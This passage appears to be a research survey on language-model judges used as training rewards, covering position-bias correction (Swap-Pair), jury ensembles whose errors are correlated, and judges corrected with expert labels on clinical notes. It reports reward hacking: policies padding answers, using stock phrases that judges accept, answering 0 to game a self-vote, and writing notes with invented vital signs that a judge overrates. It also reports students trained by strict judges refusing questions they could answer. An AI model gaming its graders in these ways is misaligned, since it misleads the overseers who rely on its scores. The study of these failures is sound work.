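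Chang and colleagues trained 16 generators with each reward, using different random seeds, for 200 steps. They compared the generators using HPSv2.1, a separate model trained to predict which images people prefer. A trained generator wins a prompt if HPSv2.1 scores its image above the untrained generator's image from the same random noise. They also used each method for best-of-8 selection without any training. On that test, a method scores 0% if it does no better than a random pick and 100% if it always picks the image that HPSv2.1 scores highest.

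| How the judge is asked | Calls per group | Best-of-8 selection: share of possible gain | Training: prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 56.2% |
| All eight at once | 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| All eight at once, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 62.1% |
| Pairs, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Pairs, both orders, votes counted | 56 | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Pairs, both orders, log-odds added (Swap-Pair) | 56 | 64.2% | 66.4% |

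Swap-Pair came first in both columns. In training, it led the single listwise call by 11.4 points and the solo ratings by 10.2.

Removing a judge's bias can also remove information that the policy could have learned from, as happened with the solo ratings. The judge saw one image at a time and could not favour the first of two, so this reward had no position bias between images. Yet it trained a generator hardly better than the one trained with the single listwise call, which has a strong position bias. The solo ratings were too coarse to separate similar images. When two images' ratings differed by less than half a point, Swap-Pair agreed with people on their order 4.8 percentage points more often than the ratings did.

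### Why order bias did less damage in training

The one-order control trailed Swap-Pair by 16.4 points in selection and by 3.84 points in training. These gaps can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the possible gain and the second is a share of prompts. It is fairer to compare how much of the distance between another method and Swap-Pair the control covered. Measured from the single listwise call, it covered 0.2 of the 16.7 points in selection and 7.6 of the 11.4 points (two-thirds) in training. Measured from the solo ratings, it covered 22% of the distance in selection and 62% in training. Either way, asking in only one order seems to have harmed training less than selection.

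Chang and colleagues suggest a reason. The image shown first won 62.5% of the control's 716,800 calls. Image 1 always came first, so its average reward was 0.625. Image 8 always came second and averaged 0.376. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 for every image number.

In selection, this bias often makes the system return an image because it has a low number. In training, low-numbered images also get extra credit, but the numbers are unrelated to what the images show, so the bias acts only as noise. The researchers say this explanation is consistent with their results but not proven. A direct test would add an order bonus of known size to the Swap-Pair reward and measure how much worse the policy performs.

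Part of the difference may also come from how the scores are used. Selection depends only on which image ranks highest, while GRPO uses all eight rewards. At the start of training, when both methods graded the same images, they agreed on the top image in only 56% of groups, but they agreed on 85% of pairs and their rewards correlated at 0.84. A method can therefore often miss the best image and still give most of the group roughly the right rewards.

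The noise explanation holds only if the attempts are numbered arbitrarily, a condition that is easy to overlook in an agent system. If the software numbered attempts in the order they finished, quick attempts would usually come first and receive the bonus. The policy could then learn to stop early. Shuffling the attempts before numbering them would prevent this without extra judge calls.

### What the second order adds

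Swap-Pair differs from the one-order control by asking about each pair in both orders and by adding log-odds instead of counting votes. The vote-counting control makes just the first change, which doubled the number of calls but raised the share of prompts won only from 62.6% to 63.2%. Adding log-odds instead of counting votes raised the share by another 3.2 points.

This pattern would make sense if vote counting turns many close pairs into ties, which removes the order bias but also discards much of the information in those pairs. The gain from the second step is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 6.9 points, and eight more seeds per method gave a gain of 2.6 points with an interval of −0.4 to 5.6. The advantage of the whole package over the one-order control is better supported. With the same extra seeds, it was 3.4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 6.4, and it stayed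 significant after correction for multiple tests.

The benefit also seems to depend on the judge. Pref-GRPO, an earlier method for training image generators, uses its own judge and compares each pair once. When Chang and colleagues applied Swap-Pair to that judge, the share of prompts won rose from 58.5% to 60.7%, but the interval for the difference ran from −3.5 to 7.9 points. A model from the same family as that judge had the smallest order effect of the five judges on MJ-Bench, so there may have been less bias to remove. Eight seeds per method may also be too few to detect a real gain of a few points.

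Swapping two images also swaps their labels, since "Image 1" becomes "Image 2", so some of what looks like position bias may be bias toward a label. Chang and colleagues tested this by showing Qwen3-VL-8B three images and reversing the numbers while leaving the images in place. The last image's share of wins fell from 45% to 19%, so the bias was largely toward the number 3. For a pair, adding the results from the two orders cancels both effects if each effect adds the same amount in either order.

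### When a worse candidate changes the winner

Averaging over orders helped the listwise judge, raising the share of prompts won from 55.0% to 62.1%. But adding a worse image can still change which image the judge picks. In one example, Chang and colleagues showed the larger Qwen3-VL-32B three images, and it picked A. When they added a fourth, D, which the generator had made for a different prompt, the judge switched to B. The same judge had rated D 1.1 out of 10 and preferred both A and B to D in pairs.

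The researchers call this candidate-set sensitivity. A consistent judge might choose D if D were better, but adding D should not change its ranking of A and B. People make similar errors, and marketing researchers have long known that adding an inferior option can shift a buyer's choice between two others.

To measure the effect, the researchers took up to 300 sets of three good images for each judge. They tested each set with one worse image added at a time, using up to fifty different images, and counted the sets in which the winner depended on the added image. Some judges pick a different winner after even tiny changes, so the researchers repeated the test with fifty nearly identical copies of one worse image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner varied in 40.1% of sets with different images and 9.0% with copies, a difference of 31.1 percentage points. Across five judges, this difference ranged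 from 22 to 31 points.

These figures cover fifty tries, so they overstate the effect of any one bad image. Adding a single worse image changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice among the original three in 26.8% of sets, but adding a plain grey square changed it in 22.4%, so almost any addition to the prompt can change a close decision. When the original images differed more in quality, the excess for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points.

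Rotating the images through every slot and averaging the answers left an excess of 26.3 points for the smaller Qwen judge and 24.7 for the larger one. Rotation balances the images' positions, but D is still in every prompt. Asking about pairs avoids this because D is absent when the judge compares A with B. With Swap-Pair, the excess was at most 1.4 points for any judge.

The same thing can happen within a rollout group, where one attempt may be much worse than the rest. Chang and colleagues kept seven images fixed and filled the eighth place with different images that lost to all seven. With a single listwise call, changing the loser changed which of the seven ranked first in 17.6 percentage points more groups than using copies of one loser did. Averaging over orders reduced this difference to 11.8 points. The single call also reversed the sign of the advantage for about one more of the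 seven images on average. Training would then encourage or discourage an image because of an unrelated failure in the group.

The pairwise rewards did not change, because any image that loses every comparison gives each of the other seven one extra win. This also holds for the one-order control, so the protection comes from asking about pairs rather than from swapping their order.

An eighth image that beats some of the seven will still change their relative rewards, as it should. Pairwise results can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. About 4% of the selection groups contained a cycle. When choosing a single winner, Swap-Pair therefore first discards any image if some rival beats both it and everything it beats, so adding such an image cannot change the winner. The training reward omits this step, so the step did not contribute to the training gains.

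The training results fit the idea that order bias and candidate-set sensitivity both matter. Generators trained with the single listwise call, which has both errors, won 55.0% of prompts. Averaging over orders, which reduces order bias, gave 62.1%, and asking about pairs in one order, which removes candidate-set sensitivity, gave 62.6%. Swap-Pair addresses both errors and reached 66.4%. The rewards also differ in how they turn answers into numbers, so these results don't cleanly separate the effects of the two errors.

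### Human ratings and longer training

HPSv2.1 is a model and makes errors, so Chang and colleagues also asked people. Five raters compared images from pairs of generators on 300 new prompts, making 1,500 judgments per comparison. With ties counted as half, they preferred the Swap-Pair generator's image 62.0% of the time over the original generator's and 58.6% of the time over that of the generator trained on the single listwise call. They preferred it to the one-order control's image 54.6% of the time, with an interval of 50.8% to 58.3%, so people can see the advantage of swapping, but it is small. The rate against vote counting was 53.1%, with an interval that includes 50%.

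The human ratings also show why the evaluation metric must be separate from the training reward. Generators trained directly on HPSv2.1 won 83.6% of prompts when scored by HPSv2.1, far more than any generator trained on the judge. But people preferred the Swap-Pair generator's images to those from the HPSv2.1-trained generators 58.1% of the time.

To see whether the gain would last, the researchers trained eight more generators with each of five rewards for 600 steps. Between steps 200 and 600, the share of prompts won rose from 67.1% to 74.3% for the Swap-Pair generators and from 64.6% to 68.1% for the one-order generators. These gains don't look like reward hacking. Colour saturation stayed within 2% of the original generator's, and two other automatic measures of quality rose throughout. Image variety fell by about 6% with Swap-Pair and 5% with the single listwise call.

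These runs used a strong KL penalty, with a weight of 0.4. At a weight of 0.04, the value in the public recipe, training on such small batches was unstable even when HPSv2.1 supplied the reward. The researchers later used the lower weight with the recipe's full batch of 1,152 images per step. After 1,000 steps, Swap-Pair generators won 79.1% of prompts, compared with 72.4% for the averaged listwise reward. That test had only three seeds per reward and did not include the one-order control with the same judge, so it is still unknown how much the second order matters under a weak penalty.

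### What the extra calls cost

Swap-Pair needs 56 judge calls per group, and the one-order control needs 28. On one GPU, a training step took 81.2 seconds with Swap-Pair, 61.5 with the one-order control and 43.6 with the single listwise call. Generating the images and updating the policy took 41.8 seconds in every case, so the judge accounted for almost half of the step with Swap-Pair.

A developer could use that time for more training steps instead. The one-order control can run 264 steps in the time Swap-Pair takes to run 200. Chang and colleagues estimate that the control would then win 65.0% of prompts, against 67.1% for Swap-Pair in the same set of runs, which shrinks the lead to 2.1 points. The single listwise call did not catch up even with 600 steps and more total computing time.

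The number of calls grows roughly with the square of the group size, so a group of 16 would need 240. Selecting the best image can take fewer calls, because the software can stop once one image has beaten all the others in both orders. Stopping early reduced the average to about 24 calls per group of eight without changing the winners. Training needs a reward for every image, so it cannot stop early. For agents, each call might contain two long trajectories instead of two pictures, and the full set of comparisons would then take much more compute.

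One way to save calls is to compare every attempt with a single reference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for chat and instruction following. In its system, Rubric-ARM, the policy generates one reference answer by always choosing the most probable next word. A judge then compares each sampled answer with the reference in both orders. The reward is the average of the two votes, so it can only be 0, ½ or 1. Eight answers would need 16 calls instead of 56, but many of the answers would tie.

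A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward averaged 55.4 on a set of instruction-following and chat tests, up from 46.8 before training. The same model trained with another judge reached 52.3. The two judges differ in many ways, and there was no run in which Rubric-ARM's judge was asked about each pair in only one order, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from swapping.

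### Random orders and judges trained to ignore order

Rubric-ARM also tries to reduce order bias in the judge itself. While training the judge on pairs with known human preferences, the researchers shuffle the order of the answers so that the judge gains nothing by favouring one position. They tested several judges with the answers in original, reversed and random order. Across six sets of test pairs, the accuracy of Rubric-ARM's judge varied by an average of 1.3 points between these arrangements. For RRM-7B, an older judge, it varied by 22.1 points, and on one test reversing the order moved accuracy from 29.6% to 75.8%. But a related judge trained without reinforcement learning varied by only 2.5 points, and the researchers did not train a version of their judge without shuffling, so the stability of Rubric-ARM's judge may have other causes.

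With shuffling, a judge gains nothing on average by preferring one slot, but it is not penalized for contradicting itself on a particular pair. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that penalty in a training method called PA-GRPO. The method puts both orders of a pair into one group and has the judge answer each several times. An answer gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, and it gains or loses a second point depending on whether it matches its counterpart in the other order. Advantages are measured against the average over both orders, so an answer that succeeds only in a favourable order earns less credit.

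Llama 3.1 8B was tested on chat answers from MT-Bench, reasoning before each verdict. This training raised how often it gave the same verdict in both orders from 68.2% to 88.0%, and its accuracy from 68.7% to 77.6%. Ordinary GRPO without the two additions reached 80.6% consistency and 75.7% accuracy, so much of the improvement came from training the judge to give correct verdicts.

A judge that has learned to ignore order needs only one call per pair, which would halve the number of judge calls for a reward like Swap-Pair. But a judge can also be consistent for the wrong reasons, for example by always choosing the longer answer. The accuracy term penalizes such a shortcut only where it disagrees with the training labels, and the researchers did not test for length bias. They also did not train a policy on the resulting judge. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons, the trained Llama judge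 still changed its verdict on about 42% of pairs when the order was swapped.

Order can matter even when the judge sees only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that choose a score from a list of described options, such as 1 to 5. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while gpt-oss-20b leaned towards the first. Reordering the options alone changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

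Two orders are not enough to balance five options, but exact balance was unnecessary. Scores averaged over ten random orders agreed with human scores about as well as scores averaged over ten balanced orders. For judges that benefited from averaging, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Agreement with human scores improved mainly for judges that started with a strong bias, so a developer can measure the bias on a small sample before paying for repeated calls.

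## A jury of five judges and the category its student stopped answering

Position swapping does not remove a judge's other preferences. A jury of several models might remove some of them if its members err on different answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether a jury protects a policy during training. Their policies answer factual questions from memory in a few words, so the results are not direct evidence about agents. But the study is large, with 814 training runs, in many of which the researchers chose the grader's errors themselves to see what each error did.

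### A reward for admitting doubt

The policies, which Yue and Vance call students, are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A student earns 1 point if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it and 0.5 if it says "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of acceptance is above one half. Each run uses 750 training questions and 120 steps of GRPO, with eight sampled answers per question and a KL penalty. The researchers then test the student on about 750 new questions.

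The graders include an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge. The open judges receive the question and the student's answer, but no reference answer, and output a probability that the answer is correct, which a cut-off turns into a verdict. With a cut-off of 0.5, the Qwen judge (Qwen3.5 9B) accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer almost everything. Telling this judge to accept an answer only if it was certain barely changed its verdicts.

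Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-offs. At their "35% cut", a judge accepts only the top-rated 35% of the untrained student's answers. At the "key-matched cut", it accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key.

A strict cut forces even a perfect grader to reject some right answers. If a share R of the answers is right and the grader accepts only a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/R of the right ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people and places, 83% of untrained Llama's answers were right. At the 35% cut, any grader must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of those right answers, and the judge determines which ones.

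### Eleven rejections

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Untrained Llama answered 12 correctly, but the Qwen judge at its 35% cut rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

To test how this training changed Llama's answers, Yue and Vance asked it for the capitals of 270 other former states, none of them in the training data. Before training, Llama had answered 187 of these questions correctly. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, including the questions about Yugoslavia (Belgrade) and Austria-Hungary (Vienna). It refused to answer only 1% of the 65 questions about present-day capitals that it had previously answered correctly.

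The judge rejected many correct answers to questions it could answer itself. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the cut-off for accepting an answer was about 98%. When the researchers asked it another set of trivia questions directly, it correctly answered 67% to 81% of those on which it had rejected a student's right answer.

GRPO can make such a rejection strongly reinforce refusal. Suppose seven of eight sampled answers name the right capital and the eighth is "I don't know". If the judge accepts the capital, the refusal earns half a point less than the other answers, so training discourages it. But if the judge rejects the capital, the refusal is the only rewarded answer, and its half point gives it an advantage of about 2.5, the same as a full point would.

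Llama also went further than its judge. The Qwen judge would have accepted 13% of Llama's right answers about the new former states, but Llama refused to give 95% of those too. In the opposite direction, the OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's right answers about present-day capitals, but the Llama trained on it refused to give only 5% of them. In both cases, the judge differed in how often it rejected answers to two kinds of question, and the student came close to always refusing one kind and always answering the other.

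Four of the open judges had this effect at the 35% cut. Their Llama students refused 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals they had known, and their Qwen students refused 53% to 82%. Strictness alone explains part of this. When the researchers used the answer key and added random rejections until students abstained as often as the judges' students, Llama still refused 50% of these capitals and Qwen 19%. Other categories are also at risk. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama students of the strict judges refused 83% of the answers they had been sure of, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training on the answer key.

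### Changing only twelve verdicts

A judge differs from an answer key in many ways, so these comparisons cannot show that the verdicts on former states caused the loss. To isolate the effect of those verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of the Mistral judge's rejections. They made versions of the list that rejected none, four, eight or all of the twelve right answers about former states, and left the other verdicts unchanged. They trained two students of each kind on each version.

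| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in a category it could answer correctly. Its answers to questions about present-day capitals barely changed in any version.

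All of these graders were strict, and their students abstained on more than 60% of new questions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a list copied from the Qwen judge at the lenient key-matched cut. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected, although in the second case it abstained on only 6% of new questions overall. Each of the three runs with the rejections lost more than any run without them.

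Two further controls show that which answers are rejected matters more than how many. One list rejected whole categories of question but no capitals. Its students abstained on at least about two-thirds of new questions but refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. Another list spread the same number of rejections at random across the questions, including both former-state and present-day capitals, and Llama then refused both. A student seems to stop answering a category when the grader rejects answers in it but accepts similar answers outside it.

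### Why the usual figures look normal

The trained students still knew most of the capitals they refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in the students' answers, Llama students of the four strict judges gave the right capital for 95% of the former states they had refused, and Qwen students for 90%. Forgetting the capitals would have been easy to detect, because the students' answers would have become wrong.

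The loss cannot show up in a student's accuracy on the questions it answers, because refusals do not count as errors. It does not show up in the abstention rate either, because the judges moved refusals from some kinds of question to others without adding to the total. At the 35% cut, students trained on the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while students trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate.

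A breakdown by category would show the damage, but someone has to choose the categories. Yue and Vance suggest a check before training that collects the answers the untrained model gives almost every time, runs the judge on them and counts the rejections in each category. For Llama, this count predicted fairly well which categories a strict judge would suppress, but it had almost no predictive value at the key-matched cut. A broad category can also hide a problem in a narrower one. Capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten categories, because most of the training questions about capitals concerned familiar countries.

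### Five judges with the same doubt

The jury consisted of all five open judges and accepted an answer if at least three of them did. The researchers set the judges' cut-offs so that the jury accepted 35% of the untrained student's answers. To save computation, they recorded the jury's verdicts once and used them as a fixed key. When they did the same with the Qwen judge alone, the Qwen student lost as many capitals as it had with the live judge.

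On fixed data, the jury told right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members did. It rated a randomly drawn right answer above a randomly drawn wrong one 96% of the time for Qwen's answers and 90% for Llama's, compared with 90% to 94% and 82% to 87% for the individual judges. But it still rejected eleven of the twelve right answers about former states for the Qwen student and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95%.

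The table compares the jury with other graders on PopQA. True reward is the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100 where "I don't know" scores 50.

| Grader | Qwen: capitals refused | Llama: capitals refused | Qwen: true reward | Llama: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | n/a | n/a | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Answer key | 0% | 2% | 71.4 | 83.7 |
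| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 72.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 82% | 98% | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Jury of five, 35% cut | 85% | 95% | 65.5 | 67.6 |

Llama's true reward fell by 13 points under the jury, mostly because it stopped giving correct answers. The jury failed to help because its members tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 17% to 29% when the first judge accepted the answer. The judges' errors overlapped even though the models come from different developers.

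The jury's failure is clearest at this strict cut. Because the jury separates right from wrong answers better than its members do, its cut could be more lenient. Yue and Vance loosened the cut until the jury rewarded as many wrong answers as single judges do at a cut of 50%. The jury then rejected two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, while single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train students on the looser jury, but in the experiment with edited verdicts, four rejections were enough to make Llama lose 85% of the category.

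### The arithmetic of shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much averaging can achieve when judges share errors. Suppose that J judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by J², since the jury's error is the average, gives

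$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl(1 + (J-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Five independent judges (ρ = 0) reduce the variance to 0.2σ². With ρ = 0.6, five judges reduce it only to (1 + 4 × 0.6)σ²/5 = 0.68σ², the same as about 1.5 independent judges (1/0.68). At the same ρ, twenty judges reduce it only to 0.62σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.6σ².

Selection makes the leftover error more harmful because it favours answers that the jury overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that in best-of-K selection, if the errors are normally distributed with variance v, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any offset common to all the answers. With eight candidates, this limit is 2.04σ for one judge, 1.68σ for the jury with ρ = 0.6 and 0.91σ for five independent judges. The proof does not cover a policy that keeps changing in response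 to the judges, as happens in reinforcement learning.

The formula describes averaged scores, while Yue and Vance's jury used majority votes, and Yue and Vance do not report a value for ρ. But the same division into shared and separate errors applies. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. When the n members of an ensemble have independent, unbiased errors, the expected true reward of the policy aligned to the ensemble approaches the best attainable value at a rate of 1/√n. If the members share a bias, the policy still converges, but to the one aligned to the biased average.

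### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Disagreement among judges is not a reliable warning of a jury's mistakes, because it does not measure the errors that the judges share. Each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u that belongs to that judge alone. With ρ = 0.6, c has a variance of 0.6σ² and u has a variance of 0.4σ². Averaging over five judges leaves c unchanged and cuts the variance of u to 0.08σ², which gives the total of 0.68σ² above. Disagreement, measured as the spread of the scores around their average, depends only on u and comes to 0.32σ².

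If the correlation rises to 0.9, the jury becomes less reliable even though its judges agree more. Its error variance grows to 0.92σ², while its disagreement shrinks to 0.08σ².

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores can get around this. Suppose all five judges give a plain answer 0.4 and a padded answer 0.6. These scores may be correct, or the plain answer may deserve 0.6 and the padded one 0.4, with every judge scoring the first 0.2 too low and the second 0.2 too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can tell the cases apart. The general proof does the same with any pattern of shared error, by adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error.

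We can tell which case is real only with information from outside the jury, such as trusted labels, or with an assumption about how the judges err. Group-relative training does not cancel this error either, because the error differs between the plain and the padded answer and reverses their ranking.

### What panels of diverse judges are worth

The case for panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and they vote independently, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Verga and colleagues applied the idea to language-model judges in 2024. Their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge.

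Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the judges in such panels are from being independent. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average member, which is easier to beat. However, a developer without labels may not know which judge is best, and using a panel avoids the risk of picking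 the worst.

A panel of more accurate judges may not be a better panel, because the judges' errors can be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of answers with known preferences. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of only 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

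The errors of frontier models and small open models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07 on average, and mixing the two groups raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, because the small models made more errors. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, so on its own it is a poor guide to which panel will be most accurate.

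### Earlier ensembles of reward models

Researchers had met the same limit before language-model judges became common, in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment. In best-of-N selection, the last two methods prevented reward hacking even with thousands of candidates. In reinforcement learning, they reduced it but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, then showed that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately. Summaries chosen by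 a single reward model won, on average, 85.3% of comparisons with the original policy's summaries. Those chosen by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining won 90%. But even the separately pretrained ensemble rewarded some of the same tricks as its members. The policy trained on it doubled the length of its summaries, and a chat policy wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data.

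Taking the lowest score protects against answers that some judges overrate. It would not have helped with the capitals of former states, which the judges underrated. An answer would have needed approval from all five judges instead of three, so with the same cut-offs this rule would have rejected at least as many of the twelve as the majority did.

Similar failures occur with language models as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics, with a reward based on how likely a judge was to say that an answer was correct. With one judge, accuracy rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging four judges, one of which was the policy itself, made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found stock phrases that most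 of the judges accepted.

### Using the student's own vote

If the judges' opinions about kinds of question cause the loss, a grader without such opinions might avoid it. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method takes 24,000 short answers and no labels, while a live judge may need more than 30,000 calls in every run.

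Averaged across the two students and three sets of questions, true reward was 0.2 points lower than for students trained on the answer key (95% interval: 1.1 lower to 0.7 higher). The Qwen student refused to name 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama student refused to name 11%.

The method works because students apply little of a grader's knowledge to new questions. Even training on the answer key, or on a judge that could see the reference answer, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training on the student's own vote. The students mainly learned to abstain on questions where their own samples would have disagreed. Stronger graders still helped. Students trained with Sonnet earned 2.0 points more on average than those trained on their own vote.

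The student's vote is also a jury, but its 32 samples all come from the student and share its misconceptions. On TriviaQA, another of the question sets, answers that 20 to 25 of Qwen's samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time. The reward encouraged these answers, and the student ended up 3.4 points below the one trained on the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but the researchers needed labelled questions to discover that Qwen was overconfident. A higher threshold can also bring back the original problem. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused to answer 59% of the questions about capitals of former states.

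The vote has to be fixed before training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a policy earned its reward for matching the current majority of its own answers to science questions. It learned to answer 0 to every question, which made every vote unanimous. It once correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. A fixed vote does not change with the policy, but it requires answers short enough to match against each other. An agent's trajectories would rarely be identical, so there may be no majority to reward.

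### What a jury can still remove

Averaging judges' scores reduces errors specific to one judge. Afrin and Shihab used panels of up to five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The full panel overrated its chosen answers less than single judges did, and it picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. More elaborate weightings did not clearly improve on a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the benefit may be a different size for stronger models.

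A plain average may not be enough in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, a different study from Soumik's. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical questions, using judges that scored each answer against a list of criteria for that question. The policy scored 0.296 on a health benchmark when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and only 0.307 when the reward was the average of the two judges' scores.

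The researchers then stopped the policy from learning from answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. They replaced each such answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, which made its advantage zero. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the policy's score to 0.347. They report repeated training runs only for a separate set of science questions, so this policy's small lead over the one trained with DeepSeek alone may be partly chance. Their best policy, which scored 0.364, was trained on rewards from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark and may have favoured a policy trained on its own rewards.

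Dropping disputed answers cannot remove a preference that both judges share. In the same experiments, policies were each trained on one of four judges, and their average answer length rose from 1,600 characters to between about 3,000 and 4,700. A jury of these judges would probably rarely disagree about length. Subtracting a length penalty from GPT-4o-mini's reward cut the average from about 3,900 characters to 1,800 without lowering the policy's score on the health questions.

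## Correcting a judge with a few labels: clinical notes

If all members of a jury share an error, their scores cannot reveal it, so a developer needs trusted labels from outside the jury to find it. When only an expert can supply those labels, the developer can get only a few and has to decide which outputs the expert should see. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) studies this choice. In its main experiment, one language model drafts clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and another grades the notes and supplies the training reward.

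Five of the six researchers, including two interns, were working for Abridge AI, whose software writes clinical notes. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model far more capable than the judge, labelled the notes in place of physicians.

### Why typical outputs hide the error

Expert labels on a random sample of a policy's outputs, like a static benchmark, will probably miss rare, bad outputs that the judge overrates. The policy can still learn to produce those outputs during training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter most for training, and that these outputs are hard to collect.

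Dandapanthula and colleagues describe the effect of training with an idealised formula. A policy trained on a reward r produces output x with probability

$$\pi_r(x) \propto \pi(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}$$

Here π(x) is the untrained policy's probability of producing x, and ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours high-reward outputs. The formula gives the exact optimum when training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/β. Real training only approximates this optimum.

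Suppose that for some visit the untrained policy writes an honest note 99% of the time and a note with invented vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, 1% of the time. Experts would score the honest note 0.8 and the other 0.5. The judge also gives the honest note 0.8, but it gives the note with invented vital signs 1.0. Averaged over the policy's notes, the judge's score is only 0.005 too high.

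With β = 20, the invented note's weight becomes 0.01 × exp(20 × 0.2), or about 0.55. The honest note's weight can stay at 0.99 because only the gap between the two scores matters. The trained policy therefore writes the invented note 0.55/(0.99 + 0.55), or 36%, of the time. With β = 30, it does so 80% of the time. If the judge had given the same scores as the experts, the policy would almost never write the invented note.

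An expert who labels eight notes has an 8% chance of seeing an invented note if they come from the untrained policy, and a 97% chance if they come from the policy trained with β = 20.

### How envelope sampling chooses outputs

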